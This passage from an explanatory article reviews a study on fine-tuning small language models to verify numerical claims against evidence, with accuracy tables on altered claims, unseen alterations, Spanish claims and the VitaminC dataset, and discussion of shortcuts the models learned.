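The next table compares the 8B model before and after this remedy and adds the study's smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. The last row gives the average recalculated without masking.

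| Test claims | 8B, trained on unaltered claims | 8B, trained on both | 0.6B, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered true claims | 95.8% | 93.2% | 84.9% |
| Range | 9.5% | 95.8% | 78.9% |
| Approximation | 8.6% | 95.7% | 87.1% |
| Random value | 12.5% | 99.5% | 95.4% |
| Word form | 7.4% | 96.3% | 76.9% |
| Negation | 7.7% | 98.1% | 100.0% |
| Masking | 5.6% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| All altered claims | 8.7% | 97.7% | 88.4% |
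| All except masking | 9.5% | 97.0% | 85.5% |

The 8B model still accepted 91.4 percent of claims whose altered form was true, so it did not achieve this by rejecting everything. Without masking, it leads GPT-5.4 Pro by about 10 points. The 0.6B model scored 14 points above GPT-5.4 Pro on the published averages but falls slightly behind without masking.

Each score comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two between the trained models are unreliable. The rise from 9 to 98 percent is large enough that this hardly matters.

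### Changes the model had not seen

The researchers trained the 8B model on five of the changes and tested it on the sixth to see whether the training carried over to new ones.

| Change left out of training | False versions rejected | True versions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation | 97.8% | 54.0% |
| Range | 95.3% | 65.8% |
| Random value | 94.0% | none |
| Negation | 67.3% | none |
| Word form | 62.0% | 93.1% |
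| Masking | 13.4% | none |

Aarnes and Setty conclude from the false versions that training on approximations, ranges or random values is largely unnecessary. The results on the true versions make this much less convincing. A model that had never trained on approximations rejected nearly all the false ones, but it also rejected 46 percent of the true ones, so it was rejecting claims partly because they contained the word "about". With unfamiliar word forms, the model instead accepted too many false claims.

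Training only on random values had an even stronger side effect. The model rejected 93.7 percent of false ranges but accepted only 18.4 percent of true ones. The researchers say it learned a reflex to "distrust the number". A model with this reflex scores well on a test in which every correct answer is "false".

### Claims in Spanish

The 8B model trained on altered English claims also did well on Spanish claims from the CheckThat! competition, although it had seen no Spanish examples of the task. Its overall accuracy rose only from 96.4 to 97.4 percent, because almost 96 percent of the Spanish test items were false and the untrained model already rejected most of them. Accuracy rose from 73.7 to 97.1 percent on the 717 items in which a change had turned a true claim false.

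The size of that gain is uncertain. The untrained model gave no readable verdict on three-quarters of the 717 items, so its score is based on 175 answers. A fairer comparison uses the 9,090 items, altered and unaltered, on which both models gave a verdict. Training raised accuracy on these by 2.3 points, a statistically significant gain. On a smaller set of 119 English claims and their altered versions, the two models did not differ significantly in accuracy, and the trained model's advantage was that it always gave an answer.

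### Changing the evidence instead

All these tests change the claim, but in practice the evidence may change while the claim stays the same. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) introduces VitaminC, a dataset built from such cases. The researchers collected Wikipedia sentences from before and after an editor changed a fact, and annotators wrote claims that only one version supports. For example, one sentence first gave Toyota Prius sales as 4.7 million and later as 5.264 million. The claim that sales exceeded 5 million is false according to the first version and true according to the second.

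Annotators avoided copying exact figures, and therefore many claims use phrases such as "more than" and "less than". In 2021, a model trained on an older dataset correctly changed its verdict for only 56 percent of pairs. Adding the VitaminC dataset to its training raised this to 86 percent.

Aarnes and Setty used 5,227 VitaminC pairs in which only a number in the evidence decides the verdict. In the table below, pair accuracy is the share of pairs for which the model judged both versions correctly. A model that ignored the evidence would score 0 because it would give the same verdict twice. The last column covers all the QuanTemp test claims, altered and unaltered.

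| Qwen3-8B trained on | VitaminC accuracy | VitaminC pair accuracy | QuanTemp accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither dataset | 91.0% | 84.3% | not reported |
| Altered QuanTemp claims | 78.4% | 54.5% | 97.5% |
| VitaminC | 98.1% | 96.6% | 80.9% |
| Both | 98.3% | 97.2% | 98.2% |

Training on altered claims made the model much worse at this task. For example, it judged that "$24.9 million" supports the claim that a film grossed more than $25 million. The same pattern appeared throughout the pairs that only this model failed. It checked whether two numbers were roughly equal, even when the claim required one to be larger. A prompt that explained this mistake raised pair accuracy to 69.2 percent, still well below the untrained model's accuracy.

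Part of the untrained model's advantage may come from its written reasoning, which ran to several hundred tokens per item. The fine-tuned models gave only a verdict, even when the prompt asked for steps. But the model trained on both datasets also gave only verdicts and did best on both tests, so the lack of written reasoning cannot fully explain the gap. The earlier training had also lacked examples of this kind of comparison.

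### Comparing values or recognising alterations

A fine-tuned model could score well by recognising traces of the alteration, without comparing any values. Aarnes and Setty argue against this by sorting the altered claims by how far the new number was from the original. The table leaves out masking, for which no distance can be calculated, and includes claims that were already false before the change.

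| Distance from the original number | Untrained model | Model trained on altered claims | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 88.0% | 95.5% | 7.5 | 62% |
| 10–25% | 90.1% | 98.6% | 8.4 | 85% |
| 25–50% | 94.1% | 99.4% | 5.3 | 90% |
| 50–100% | 94.1% | 98.8% | 4.8 | 80% |
| Over 100% | 96.7% | 99.6% | 2.9 | 88% |

Training improved scores most for numbers close to the original. The researchers argue that a model that only recognised alterations should improve equally at every distance, or most where the change is most obvious. But the untrained model already scored 96.7 percent on the most distant numbers, so it could gain at most 3.3 points there. The last column, calculated from the published scores, adjusts for this limit. By that measure, training helped least with the closest numbers, the opposite of the pattern the researchers emphasise.

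Other results from the study are better evidence that the model compares the claim with the evidence. True and false word forms look alike, as do true and false ranges and approximations. The trained model accepted 89 to 93 percent of the true versions and rejected about 96 percent of the false ones, so it could not have relied on their format alone. On VitaminC, each pair tests the same claim against two versions of the evidence, so the claim contains no alteration to recognise. The model judged both versions correctly for more than half of the pairs.

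Every masked claim in the training data is labelled false, so a model can learn to reject any claim that contains "#" symbols without reading the evidence. Training on masking alone produced a perfect score on masked claims but scores of only 18 to 39 percent on the other changes. Negation has the same weakness, since a negated percentage is always labelled false. The training therefore seems to have taught models to compare values to some extent, mostly by checking for rough equality, and to reject claims that contain certain symbols.

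### Supplied evidence and simple mismatches

The researchers supplied gold evidence for every claim, and results would probably be worse if a system had to find its own evidence. When Usmanova and colleagues replaced search results with gold evidence on general fact-checking datasets, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points. No one has tested whether the fine-tuned models keep their advantage when the evidence is incomplete or irrelevant.

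The six changes also leave out some common mistakes. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) classifies the errors reported in 234 corrections from the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei*. Of the 79 errors involving numbers, 29 were wrong values, 24 wrong dates, 15 wrong numbers of digits and 11 wrong units or periods, such as "per barrel" for "per gallon". The six changes do not alter the number's unit, so they do not test for the last kind of error. Random replacement keeps the number's length, so it cannot imitate a missing zero, although some of the false word forms do.

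A model can catch most of the false claims by finding one figure in the evidence and comparing it with the claim. Checking whether unemployment halved over a decade takes two figures and a division, and a model could score 98 percent on these tests without being able to do that calculation.
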